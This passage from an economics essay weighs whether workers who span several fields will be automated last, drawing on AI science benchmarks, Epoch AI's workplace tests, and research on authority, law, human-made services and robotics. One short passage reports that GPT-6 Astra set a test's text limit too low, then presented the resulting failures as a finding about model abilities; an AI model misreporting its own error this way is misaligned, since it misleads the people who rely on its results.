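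The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, matched or beat the paper's result on 47.8 per cent of the problems. Fifteen problems drew on more than one scientific domain, such as protein biology and molecular design. For ten of the agents, Wang and colleagues found a median gap of −0.21 on these problems and −0.13 on the other 75. Nine of the ten had a wider gap on the cross-discipline problems.

The third benchmark, *XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), varies the number of fields directly. In each conversation, a model answers a series of related scientific questions that together draw on one to four of 20 fields. The model succeeds in a conversation if it gets more than a fixed share of the answers right. The table gives averages for six large models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on questions with definite answers. Recall is roughly the share of the reference answer's words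 that appear in the model's answer.

| Fields combined | Successful conversations | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.7% | 28.8% |
| 2 | 28.1% | 25.8% |
| 3 | 26.7% | 22.5% |
| 4 | 27.1% | 18.2% |

Gong and colleagues describe a collapse that speeds up as the number of fields rises. The recall figures fit this loosely, with drops of 3.0, 3.3 and 4.3 points. The success rate for conversations doesn't, because nearly all of its decline comes with the second field and it then stays flat. This pattern is discouraging for workers whose jobs span four fields, since it suggests that AI that handles two fields may handle four almost as well.

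### Whether harder questions explain the drop

All three benchmarks suggest that problems that cross fields are harder for AI systems, but the difficulty may have other causes, such as the problems' length or the amount of data involved. Han and colleagues acknowledge that counting subfields does not isolate difficulty.

Han and colleagues' analysis of errors gives some reason to suspect another cause for the gap. The most common problem, accounting for about a third of the typical model's errors, was misreading images, for example by taking the wrong value from a curve. Another fifth came from relying on familiar science when the image showed something else. Failures of coordination were minor enough to be grouped with all the remaining errors. If cross-discipline questions contain more images to read, models would score lower on them even if they had no trouble combining fields. Several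 Claude models also refused some questions about viruses, and Han and colleagues counted the refusals as wrong answers. That would widen the gap if such questions cross disciplines more often than others.

In *NatureBench*, agents matched the published result on 33.1 per cent of single-discipline problems and 28.0 per cent of cross-discipline ones. There were only fifteen cross-discipline problems, so the gap amounts to about four successes per agent instead of five. Success rates varied far more by scientific domain, from 17.9 per cent in biomedical modelling to 60 per cent in relational reasoning, so a few extra problems from the difficult domains could produce the whole gap. Nine of the ten agents did worse on cross-discipline problems, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they all attempted the same fifteen, and two or three unusually hard ones would lower every agent's score.

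*XDomainBench* comes closest to a fair comparison between questions that combine fields and questions from a single field. Gong and colleagues compared scores on the first question of each conversation, where no earlier mistake could affect the answer. Models scored lower when that question combined fields than when it came from one of the same fields alone. But the combined questions were also rated more difficult, and the ratings depend partly on how well a set of trial models did. If combining fields causes models to make mistakes, it will also raise the difficulty rating, so it is almost impossible to tell whether the combination made the questions harder or they were harder for other reasons.

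The ranking of the models is also odd. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model released in 2023, succeeded in 74.6 per cent of single-field conversations, while GPT-5.2 managed 42.5 per cent. Gong and colleagues credit Mixtral's design, in which different parts of the network handle different pieces of text. That may be right, but it seems unlikely that Mixtral is better at science than GPT-5.2, and the marking may partly reward answers that happen to be worded like the reference. When an AI judge marked the answers by meaning instead, average accuracy still fell, from 37.1 per cent with one field to 26.8 per cent with four, so the decline seems real for these questions even if the ranking is unreliable.

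Even a system that combines fields perfectly should score somewhat lower on cross-discipline questions, because a question with more parts gives any solver more chances to fail, as in the O-ring model. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, models averaged 38.6 per cent on single-discipline questions and 32.0 per cent on cross-discipline ones. If a question had two independent parts from different disciplines, and a model got each part right 38.6 per cent of the time, it would get both right only 15 per cent of the time. That figure is too low as a standard, because a real cross-discipline question is not two whole questions joined together, and a model that can do one part is more likely than average to do the other. But the calculation shows that a drop of 6.6 points does not require any special weakness at integration.

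### Whether people do any better

The claim about generalists needs evidence that combining fields lowers AI performance more than human performance. Neither Han and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues compare the models' drop with a drop among people, whose performance probably falls too.

A specialist's success rate probably falls far more than the models' when a problem spans several disciplines. In the earlier flood example, the hydrologist working without AI succeeded on 90 per cent of hydrology problems but only 18 per cent of whole schemes. Those numbers are invented, but few chemists would claim to interpret a cell biologist's results as well as their own.

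AI can do worse on interdisciplinary problems than on single-discipline ones and still have its biggest advantage over human specialists there. A hypothetical chemist might correctly answer 70 per cent of chemistry questions but only 25 per cent of questions that also require biology. The average model in *Science Edge Evaluation* scored about 36 per cent on the first kind and 32 per cent on the second, so it would lose to this chemist by a wide margin on chemistry alone but win on the interdisciplinary questions. An employer comparing these results would automate the interdisciplinary questions first.

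Wang and colleagues do have a human standard of sorts, because researchers produced each published result. The wider gap on cross-discipline problems might mean that people are relatively good at them. But the researchers could spend much longer than the agent's four hours, and a team of specialists may have done what an individual generalist could not. Journals also select papers that report good results.

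Breadth seems to help the AI systems themselves. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, the 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3 per cent, while the four models trained specially for science averaged 25.0 per cent. Han and colleagues caution that the two groups also differ in size and training, so specialisation may not explain the gap. Still, a firm that wants an AI system for work across disciplines doesn't appear to need a specialised one.

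### New connections and hard diagnoses

Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question*, a blog post from February 2025, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wondered why models that had memorised nearly all human knowledge had not "been able to make a single new connection" that led to a discovery. Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure. The blog's author had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked them, but was less sure by 2025.

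Patel's observation is out of date as a claim about discovery. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were resolved in six months during a wave of AI results.

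But Patel asked about connections, and a proof can be new without carrying an idea from one field to another. Counting these results as evidence of integration would require tracing where the methods in each proof came from. The results are also extreme examples of solving set problems, because mathematicians chose the questions long ago and everyone agrees on what would count as an answer. The lead has neither a question chosen in advance nor an agreed standard for the answer.

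*NatureBench* has clearer examples of methods moving between fields. In 45.5 per cent of the runs that matched a published result, the agent turned a scientific problem into a standard machine-learning prediction problem and solved that. Wang and colleagues contrast this with genuine scientific invention. That may be too harsh, since much of what interdisciplinary people do is apply methods from a field they know to another.

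But the agents used this kind of prediction method rather indiscriminately, in 41.4 per cent of all runs. They usually understood the problem but often couldn't tell which field's methods suited it. Choosing the wrong method was the most common reason for failure (45.1 per cent of failures), while misunderstanding the problem accounted for only about 3 per cent. Agents whose method belonged to the same broad family as the paper's matched its result in 37.7 per cent of runs, compared with 29.6 per cent for the others.

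Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in the journal Science that compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83 per cent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 per cent. The system's lead was smaller on more typical emergency cases, where the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

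This result is probably the strongest evidence against the claim that generalists will be automated last. The physicians were generalists, at least within medicine, and the system had to decide which evidence to collect rather than answer a question from a complete file. If the lead's advantage is knowing what to ask next, Microsoft's study suggests that AI can learn that too.

The study is a limited guide to jobs. A generalist physician would normally refer a very hard case to a specialist, so the 36 per cent figure doesn't measure how often a hospital would diagnose such cases correctly. Simulated patients also can't arrive late or withhold embarrassing details. Each case had a correct diagnosis, whereas flood planners have to weigh the cost of a wall against the loss of people's gardens. General practice may also be closer to the tax lawyer's work than to the lead's, because its many branches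 share training and similar standards of evidence.

### Judging evidence and choosing problems

AI looks weaker when nobody has selected the relevant evidence in advance. Han and colleagues reran their questions without the images, so many could no longer be answered properly. The models noted that something was missing in only 9.2 per cent of 31,248 responses. This figure may overstate the problem, since the instructions asked for an answer and the text sometimes contained clues. But a flood-planning lead would be expected to notice if a scheme arrived without its river data.

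More information doesn't necessarily solve this. Han and colleagues gave eleven models web search and let ten of them also run code. With these tools, the models corrected 708 wrong answers but got 250 questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly. Almost half of the new errors occurred because a model badly combined what it had found with the original evidence. The best score rose only from 54.9 to 56.1 per cent.

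The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored an average of 65 per cent in the first round, where 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a text limit too low for the models it was testing to finish, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

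A knowledgeable person could make the same mistake, but a good researcher would suspect the set-up after seeing such a result. This skill doesn't belong to any single field, and the lead needs it whenever the river model's results conflict with the residents' accounts.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models reached the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. But in research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so asking a model to check itself may not help much.

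If the tasks and marking stayed the same between October and November, Fable 5.2 removed about half of the shortfall that remained with Fable 5.1. OpenAI's model made no such progress. Epoch has already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and the staff now partly automate that step. Judgement in open-ended work is improving, though apparently less regularly than scores on set problems.

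Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes the same unevenness from a user's point of view. He writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, though he adds that most feedback on the model has been negative.

Much of a generalist's work also involves finding relevant facts in large collections of documents. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from weeks-long projects, with thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3 per cent of the tasks. On 31 tasks, no model reached 50 per cent.

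The 3 per cent figure is consistent with a model meeting most of the individual criteria. For example, if each task had 20 independent criteria and a model met each one 84 per cent of the time, it would meet all 20 on about 3 per cent of tasks. Whether that is good enough depends on how much a missed criterion affects the rest of the work. A council can correct a misspelt street name in a flood plan, but a single missed by-law can make the whole plan useless. For now, a person still has to tell these errors apart, and there is still plenty of that work to do.

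### Choosing between research proposals

None of these tests isolates the choice of problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tries to measure it in one field, AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote sets of research proposals. Four experienced researchers scored the proposals in each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test includes only judgements that the researchers felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. A model passes if it prefers the same proposal as the researchers.

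The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77 per cent. Random guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent on that many pairs, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing.

Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions, getting 69 per cent right. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that this is because models give too much weight to how closely each proposal sticks to the question when both answer the same one. A good researcher may prefer a proposal that answers a slightly different and more useful question.

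Newer models have not closed the gap. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE…* (Sarah Wang, 2026) describes a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With so few pairs, it is risky to conclude that any model has become worse, but the rerun gives no sign that models' progress on hard problems they are given carries over to this kind of choice.

The result has limitations. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 used very little text to think and had no web search. With more time, the researchers and Fable 5 might have judged differently. The proposals also come from a single field, so the test concerns the choice of problems and doesn't require combining disciplines. No comparable test seems to exist in which specialists from several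 fields choose between interdisciplinary proposals.

The 77 per cent figure also overstates how reliable the human standard is. Before discussion, the researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after discussion and the filter for confidence, and to 77 per cent only after Baig and colleagues removed the pairs with similar scores. So across the full range of proposals, experienced people in the same field often disagreed about which research was worth doing.

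People from four different fields would hardly agree more often. The council may believe that the lead's recommendations are better than an AI system's, but flood plans have no known correct answer to check them against, and a town builds only one of the schemes it considers. The lead could therefore be unable to prove even a large advantage over the AI, and the council could fail to notice if the AI became better.

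## Other reasons a job may outlast the rest

Even if the council can't tell whether the lead or an AI system recommends better schemes, it may keep the lead for other reasons. Somebody has to answer to the town if a wall fails, residents may not want to discuss their gardens with a machine, and the job includes walking along the riverbank. Many specialists' jobs have these features too. If these features are what protect jobs, generalists may last longer only because their jobs tend to have them, not because of their breadth.

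### Authority to decide

Garicano thinks the cost of splitting up tasks is only part of why employers need people. In Silicon Continent, he describes an organisation as a coalition of people with legitimate but conflicting goals. Marketing staff want to buy advertisements, engineers want to spend more on AI, and a manager has to decide who loses.

Garicano bases his case for keeping a person in that role on older economics. Kenneth Arrow argued that nobody can inspect information before buying it, because anyone who has inspected it already has it. People who hold information often have reasons to distort it, so others have to rely on trust, which is hard to buy. Garicano takes trusting people to mean expecting that they will lose their reputation if they cheat, and will still be around to suffer for it. Oliver Williamson added the problem of hold-up. The AI company xAI could have built its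 Colossus facility anywhere, but once it had sunk billions into the Memphis site, the city could demand concessions. A manager who will meet the same people again has a reputation to use in such disputes, and Garicano argues that an AI agent doesn't.

The last part of the argument draws on Oliver Hart and John Moore's work on residual decision rights. These are the authority to decide what contracts and procedures leave open. A contract for a flood wall may give a completion date without saying what happens if the builders find a badger sett on the route. Someone must then choose between a delay and a more expensive route. Garicano considers this an institutional role more than a cognitive task. Whoever fills it needs to know things that people tell only those they trust, has to risk being sued or dismissed, and must make the decision acceptable to those who lose by it. According to Markus'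 Academy, he also said that people who can't judge an outcome judge the process instead.

The possibility of a lawsuit is probably the weakest of these reasons for employing a particular person. A resident whose house floods can try to sue the council whether a person or an AI system chose the scheme. Dismissal and legitimacy depend more on having a person, since residents are unlikely to be as satisfied if the council replaces its software after a flood as they would be if it dismissed whoever was responsible.

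Employers may also have a reason to let people decide even when AI would choose better. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who can give a decision to either a person or an AI system. The AI's choice is closer to what the employer wants, but the person puts more effort into studying the options if the final choice is theirs. A lead who expects the software to overrule every recommendation might not bother to sit through a third evening of residents' complaints. The council no longer has this reason to let the lead decide once it can do without the lead's effort.

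Other work suggests that AI could shift authority from one person to another. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI can write down local knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads, which changes who should hold control. If an AI system recorded everything the lead knows about the town's drains, and did the same in nineteen other towns, a national agency could decide on flood schemes for all twenty. Someone at the agency would then have the authority that the twenty leads had before.

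Garicano accepts that AI could in principle acquire the standing to decide, but he notes that company registries, professional licensing and courts that can compel testimony took centuries to build, and that AI has no equivalents. Legislatures can change the rules, so his argument supports the claim that these jobs will be automated later better than the claim that they never will be.

### What the law reserves for people

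Some laws already require a qualified person. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) gives the example of company accounts, which AI can draft but only a human chartered accountant can certify. India's traffic law also requires a driver in effective control, which in practice rules out driverless vehicles, although they already carry freight in the United States. According to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), AI legal advice that no licensed lawyer has reviewed may count as unauthorised practice of law in some jurisdictions. Similarly, Coy notes that radiologists sign diagnoses in their own names.

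A legal requirement for a human signature may preserve an occupation but only a few of the jobs in it. Suppose ten accountants each spend four hours of a 40-hour week checking and signing accounts, and AI takes over the rest of their work. One accountant could do all the checking and signing. If checking the AI's work takes three times as long, the firm would need three accountants. The number of jobs depends on how thorough a check the law requires and how much extra work the firm can attract.

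People can also be bad at the checks that justify such rules. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites an experiment in which inexperienced readers of mammograms rated 79.7 per cent of them correctly, but only 19.8 per cent when the AI's suggestion was wrong. If signatories mostly approve whatever the AI produces, the requirement gives victims somebody to blame but prevents few mistakes. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* argues that compulsory human review raises costs and keeps people from getting legal help. Some jurisdictions are testing "regulatory sandboxes", where AI legal services operate under modified rules. Insurance could also compensate clients without making a lawyer responsible for every answer.

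These rules can protect a narrow specialist such as an auditor, whose signature the law requires even if the auditor knows little outside accounting. A policy researcher who combines hydrology, economics and law in briefings for the lead, but doesn't sign or decide anything, has no such protection. That researcher may know more fields than the lead and still be easier to replace.

### Services that customers want from a person

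Customers may also pay for work because a person did it. Imas notes in *What will be scarce?* that spending shifts as people get richer. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, compared with under 2 per cent now, because food became cheap and people can eat only so much. If AI makes standard goods cheap too, Imas expects people to spend more of their income in what he calls the relational sector, where the person who provides a service is part of its value. His examples include nurses, therapists, teachers, personal chefs and live performers. He estimates that such sectors already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

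Part of his evidence is that people value things more when others can't have them. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, asked people the most they would pay for a custom-made T-shirt. Some of them first heard that the experimenters would bar a random subset of participants from buying it. Those who could still buy it then offered nearly 50 per cent more. In an auction, after two of six bidders were excluded at random, the other four bid almost 60 per cent more on average than bidders did when all six took part. The effect disappeared when the remaining bidders knew that those excluded had wanted the shirt less than they did, which suggests that scarcity alone wasn't the cause.

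Imas and Graelin Mandel then tested whether AI reduces this premium. People bid for art prints that differed in how much AI had contributed and in whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of human-made prints, but only 21 per cent to the value of AI-made ones.

Patients don't usually value a nurse for being exclusive, so care jobs would have to last for another reason, possibly moral objection to automating them. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey in which 2,357 American adults rated samples from a list of 940 occupations. They supported automating 30 per cent of the occupations with current AI and 58 per cent if AI did the work better and more cheaply, but even then they rejected it for clergy, childcare workers and therapists. These are opinions about an imagined technology,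 and people may choose differently when they face a long waiting list or a high fee.

In creative work, what people say in surveys has already differed from what they buy. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a person, and *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many experiments in which people rated the same work lower after hearing that a machine had made it. In *Creative destruction* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann instead tested what people would pay. Participants designed small computer games with an AI coding agent, while another AI system designed games without human help. Other participants then stated the most they would pay to play each game for at least a minute, in a set-up where they might really have to pay.

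In the first of the three studies, buyers offered 47 cents on average for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. The AI's games also beat those of professional game developers, graphic designers and content creators. The AI's advantage was about the same whether or not buyers were told who had designed a game. Across the studies, it was 6.8 cents when they didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did.

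A one-minute game is a poor stand-in for a concert or a course of therapy, and Conlon and Schwardmann say their results may not extend to music or books. The results may not even conflict with those for prints, since anyone can copy a game. But they weaken the idea that a "made by a person" label will protect ordinary creative jobs.

Tastes can also change with experience. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) compared conversations in which 944 people received support from either AI or another participant. AI support was better only when people had chosen it, but it shifted their preferences even when they hadn't. The study didn't compare AI with trained therapists.

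In a comment on Imas's essay, the economist Philip Trammell objects that people have become hundreds of times richer since the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers. He adds that the rich have always bought more human service than the poor, but inventors keep creating new things to buy instead. In the essay, Imas responds to similar arguments by saying only that he expects the relational sector to remain substantial, even if labour's share of total income falls.

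Strong demand for human presence also doesn't guarantee many jobs. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) cites the record 159 million people who attended Live Nation concerts in 2025 as evidence of this demand. But one singer can perform for a whole stadium, so concerts need far fewer performers per customer than therapy needs therapists, who see one patient at a time.

This explanation applies most strongly to therapists, who are specialists trained in a single discipline. Game designers have a much broader role that combines programming, graphic design and psychology, but players in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment paid no extra for a human designer.

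### Physical work in changing places

A job may also last longer if it involves physical work. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025, updated November 2026), Dominski, Boes and Lee measured how much jobs' exposure scores rose between the AI that preceded chatbots and today's agents. On a 100-point scale, the score rose by 65 for computer programmers and by under 10 for roofers and dishwashers. Part of this gap comes from the method, because a third of the score depends on whether a person keeps an advantage through physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgement, and the ratings cover software but not progress in robotics.

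Robots are common where work is repetitive. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reports a record number of industrial robots, but a widening gap between these practical machines and humanoids, which are built roughly like people and could in principle work wherever people do. A factory can bring identical parts to a robot in the same position every time, whereas a roofer works on a different roof at every address and may find rotten timber that nobody knew about.

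The humanoid robot industry is still small. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a count of more than 38,000 shipped worldwide in the first three quarters of 2026, with most of the latest growth coming from theme parks, shops and public venues. Blake (2026) writes in *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026* that humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge and can't reliably open varied packaging. The United States had 1.4 million maids and housekeeping cleaners in 2019, according to Dominski and colleagues. Even if every robot in that count did one cleaner's full-time job there, together they would replace fewer than 3 per cent of those workers.

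But shipments are growing quickly. Modern Robotics' *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate of 16,500 for the third quarter, 347 per cent more than a year earlier. Two more years of such growth would bring shipments to about 1.3 million a year. Few products keep growing that fast, and demand may run out first, because Anthropic estimates that robots can compete with people on cost for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. But The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026) says the robots may be used first in homes. Homes are among the most varied workplaces, so success there would undermine the idea that variety protects physical work.

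For now, this explanation applies to a roofer, who knows only one trade, but not to a sustainability consultant who combines engineering, accounting and environmental law entirely at a desk.

### Separating breadth from authority

The flood-planning lead has all of these protections to some degree, so the job's survival wouldn't show that breadth matters. Defenders of the generalist can reply that the lead has authority because of breadth. When the hydrologist wants a higher wall and the lawyer says planning rules forbid it, the council needs someone who understands both. This fits Garicano's expectation, reported by Markus' Academy, that people who understand an organisation's workflows, its AI tools and the people affected will benefit in the near future. Breadth would then protect generalists indirectly, by getting them the deciding role.

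That is plausible, but many people make decisions without such knowledge. Elected councillors approve flood schemes with no training in hydrology, and judges settle engineering disputes. If AI can explain each field well enough, the council could choose someone to decide because they are fair and trusted, such as a hydrologist whom residents have known for twenty years.

A simple count of who keeps their job can't show whether breadth protects workers. Suppose that when AI arrives, 90 per cent of workers with authority to decide keep their jobs, compared with 60 per cent of those without it, and breadth makes no difference. If generalists have such authority more often, a larger share of them will still keep their jobs.

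| Workers | With authority | Without authority | Keep their jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 generalists | 80, of whom 72 stay | 20, of whom 12 stay | 84 |
| 100 specialists | 20, of whom 18 stay | 80, of whom 48 stay | 66 |

In this example, generalists appear much safer even though breadth protects nobody. A fairer test would compare generalists with specialists who have the same authority, and then compare equally broad workers with and without authority. The workers in each comparison should also do similar amounts of physical work and have similar contact with customers. Dominski and colleagues' ratings can't support these comparisons because they combine presence, trust, authority and judgement in one question.

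Even that comparison could mislead, since employers may give both broad work and authority to their most capable staff. A rule change would provide better evidence. Suppose some councils move the final decision from their flood-planning leads to an elected committee, for reasons unrelated to the leads or to AI, while other councils leave it with the leads. If the councils that moved the decision keep their leads as advisers just as long as the others keep theirs, authority wasn't what protected the leads. If they let their leads go sooner, authority was at least part of the protection.

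Researchers could test whether breadth earns people authority by looking at whom councils appoint to new decision-making roles once AI can explain all four fields. If councils still prefer broadly trained people over equally experienced and trusted specialists, the generalists' reply is probably right.

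## Which skills gain value when AI takes over tasks

A flood-planning lead who keeps the job can still end up earning less, because pay depends partly on whether AI makes the lead's remaining skills harder or easier to replace. Economists know a good deal about how automation changes the value of difficult tasks, social skills and analysis, but much less about its effect on the value of breadth.

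### How to tell whether a skill complements AI

A skill complements AI if better AI makes an hour of that skill more valuable. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, imagine an occupation that produces ten reports from equal amounts of software and analysts' time. If AI doubles what the software can do, output rises to 13.3 reports when software and analysts can't easily replace each other, and to 14.8 when they can. But analysts' time gains less value in the second case. By the same formula, an extra hour of it adds 8 per cent more to output than before, compared with 78 per cent more in the first case.

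Nobody can directly observe in a real office which skills gain value when AI takes over tasks, so researchers look for signs in pay, working time and job advertisements, each of which can mislead. Steele and Cruz found that occupations in which people often used Claude as a helper paid up to $7,000 a year more than those in which they often handed it whole tasks. But the salaries date from 2022 and the records of Claude use from August 2025, so AI can't have caused the difference. Well-paid work may simply be harder to delegate. The records also don't separate work use from personal use.

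Working time is an even weaker sign of a skill's value. The lead spends eight hours of a 40-hour week, or 20 per cent, with residents. If AI takes over the budget and the lead spreads the freed hours evenly, that share rises to 25 per cent, whether or not the council values the meetings more.

Job advertisements show only the skills that employers choose to list, and the share asking for a skill can rise without any new vacancies for it. If 30 out of 100 advertisements ask for leadership and employers stop placing 25 of the other 70, the share that asks for leadership rises from 30 to 40 per cent. Advertisements also don't record what happens to people who already have jobs. To address this, *AI in Demand* (Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt, 2025) combines German vacancies with administrative records of workers from 2017 to 2023.

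If pay and employment in a job both rise, employers probably want more of the skill it requires. If pay rises while employment falls, the job may have become too difficult for some of the people who used to do it.

### Removing the easy or the difficult part of a job

Autor and Thompson (2025) build a theory around this last possibility in *Expertise*. They assume that everyone in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines don't, and that some of these tasks need specialised knowledge. When machines take over the easier tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. Pay falls when machines take over the most expert tasks, because more people can then do the job.

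Autor and Thompson (2026) explain in *Beyond Job Displacement* that removing the easy tasks from a job excludes less expert workers. The difficult tasks were always part of the job, but workers now have to focus more on them. An accounting clerk who kept perfect ledgers but handled disputes badly might have been worth employing when disputes took an hour a week, but not when they fill the day.

Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. The accounting clerks mostly lost their simpler work, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving. The inventory clerks lost expert work, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking. Autor and Thompson give these figures, with pay adjusted for inflation:

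| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Typical hourly pay, 1980 | Typical hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 per cent while their number fell by almost a third, whereas inventory clerks' pay fell by 13 per cent while their number nearly tripled. An exposure score that only counted each occupation's routine tasks would not have predicted this difference.

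To test the theory more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost or gained. They rated a task as more expert if its description used words that are rare in ordinary English and belong to a recognisable field, such as plumbing or ornithology. Across 303 American occupations, relative pay fell and employment rose where expert tasks disappeared, and the reverse happened where inexpert tasks did. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks grew and paid more, while those that lost tasks shrank, though their pay didn't fall.

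These are observed results, but they concern computers rather than modern AI. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that the decline in accounting clerks could be explained by productivity rising faster than demand for their work. Because the method measures expertise by vocabulary, it would probably rate the flood-planning lead's most difficult task as inexpert, since "Meet residents, weigh the evidence and recommend a scheme" contains no technical words.

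The theory also ranks all expertise on one scale, so anyone who can do a difficult task can do every easier one. That assumption doesn't fit hydrology and law, because someone can be expert in one and not know the other. Suppose the lead has to be competent in four fields, a quarter of applicants are competent in each, and competence in one field is independent of competence in the others. Only one applicant in 256 then qualifies. If AI handles the law so well that the lead doesn't need to know any, one in 64 qualifies, and if it handles the budget as well, one in 16 does.

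The lead is scarce because few people know all four fields. Each field that AI removes from the requirements would quadruple the number of competitors if skill in one field were unrelated to skill in the others. The actual increase would be smaller, because people who are good at one subject are often good at others. A hydrologist who never needed law faces no new competitors when AI can do the legal work. If AI takes over only the easy part of each field, such as drafting and routine calculation, the council still needs someone who knows all four.

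### Early evidence from job advertisements

Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey tested the expertise theory on AI. They analysed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 (King's College London, *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs*, 2026). Occupations with many tasks exposed to AI had 6.1 per cent fewer postings on average. Wages rose where AI could do the less skilled part of the job, as with a human resources specialist who no longer has to do the paperwork, and fell where it could do the specialised part, as with junior software engineers.

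In the interview *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, Singh (2026) quotes Klein Teeselink as saying that the study compares jobs with the same number of exposed tasks. This design suits the question well because it holds the amount of exposure constant and varies only where in the job it falls. Klein Teeselink calls the evidence early, and Steele and Cruz describe the wage gain as slight over two and a half years. The study also doesn't show whether a given employer had automated anything.

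The *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), from the consultancy PwC, sorts vacancies in much the same way. It reports that AI does the basic work in 22 per cent of advertised jobs, which are thriving, and the complex work in another 52 per cent, which are falling behind. If PwC has sorted the jobs correctly, more than twice as many vacancies are in the group where the theory predicts lower pay.

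PwC also finds that junior roles highly exposed to AI are seven times as likely as the least exposed ones to require traditionally senior skills, such as leadership and strategic thinking. The ratio doesn't show how common these requirements are, since it could mean 70 per cent against 10 or 7 per cent against 1. The gap could be a sign that judgement is gaining value, but advertisements for junior analysts probably mentioned strategy more often than those for junior roofers long before AI. Changes over time within the same role would be better evidence.

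### Winners and losers in the same occupation

All these comparisons treat everyone in an occupation as alike, although two people with the same job title can be good at different parts of the job. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, try to predict who gains when AI changes how workers spend their time. They grouped O\*NET's tasks into 38 categories and had a language model estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each category. By these estimates, workers spend more than half their time on a single category in only 2 per cent of occupations.

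They also needed to know how good people are at each task, which no database records. They inferred it from wages and career choices in a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979. For example, economists and software engineers both write code, but economists also write papers. If someone has done both jobs, their pay as an engineer shows how well they code, and their pay as an economist then shows how well they write.

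In the model, automation changes a worker's pay in two ways. One is the same for everyone in the occupation. The other depends on the worker:

change in log pay = share of time on the automated task × (average log skill at the remaining tasks − log skill at the automated task)

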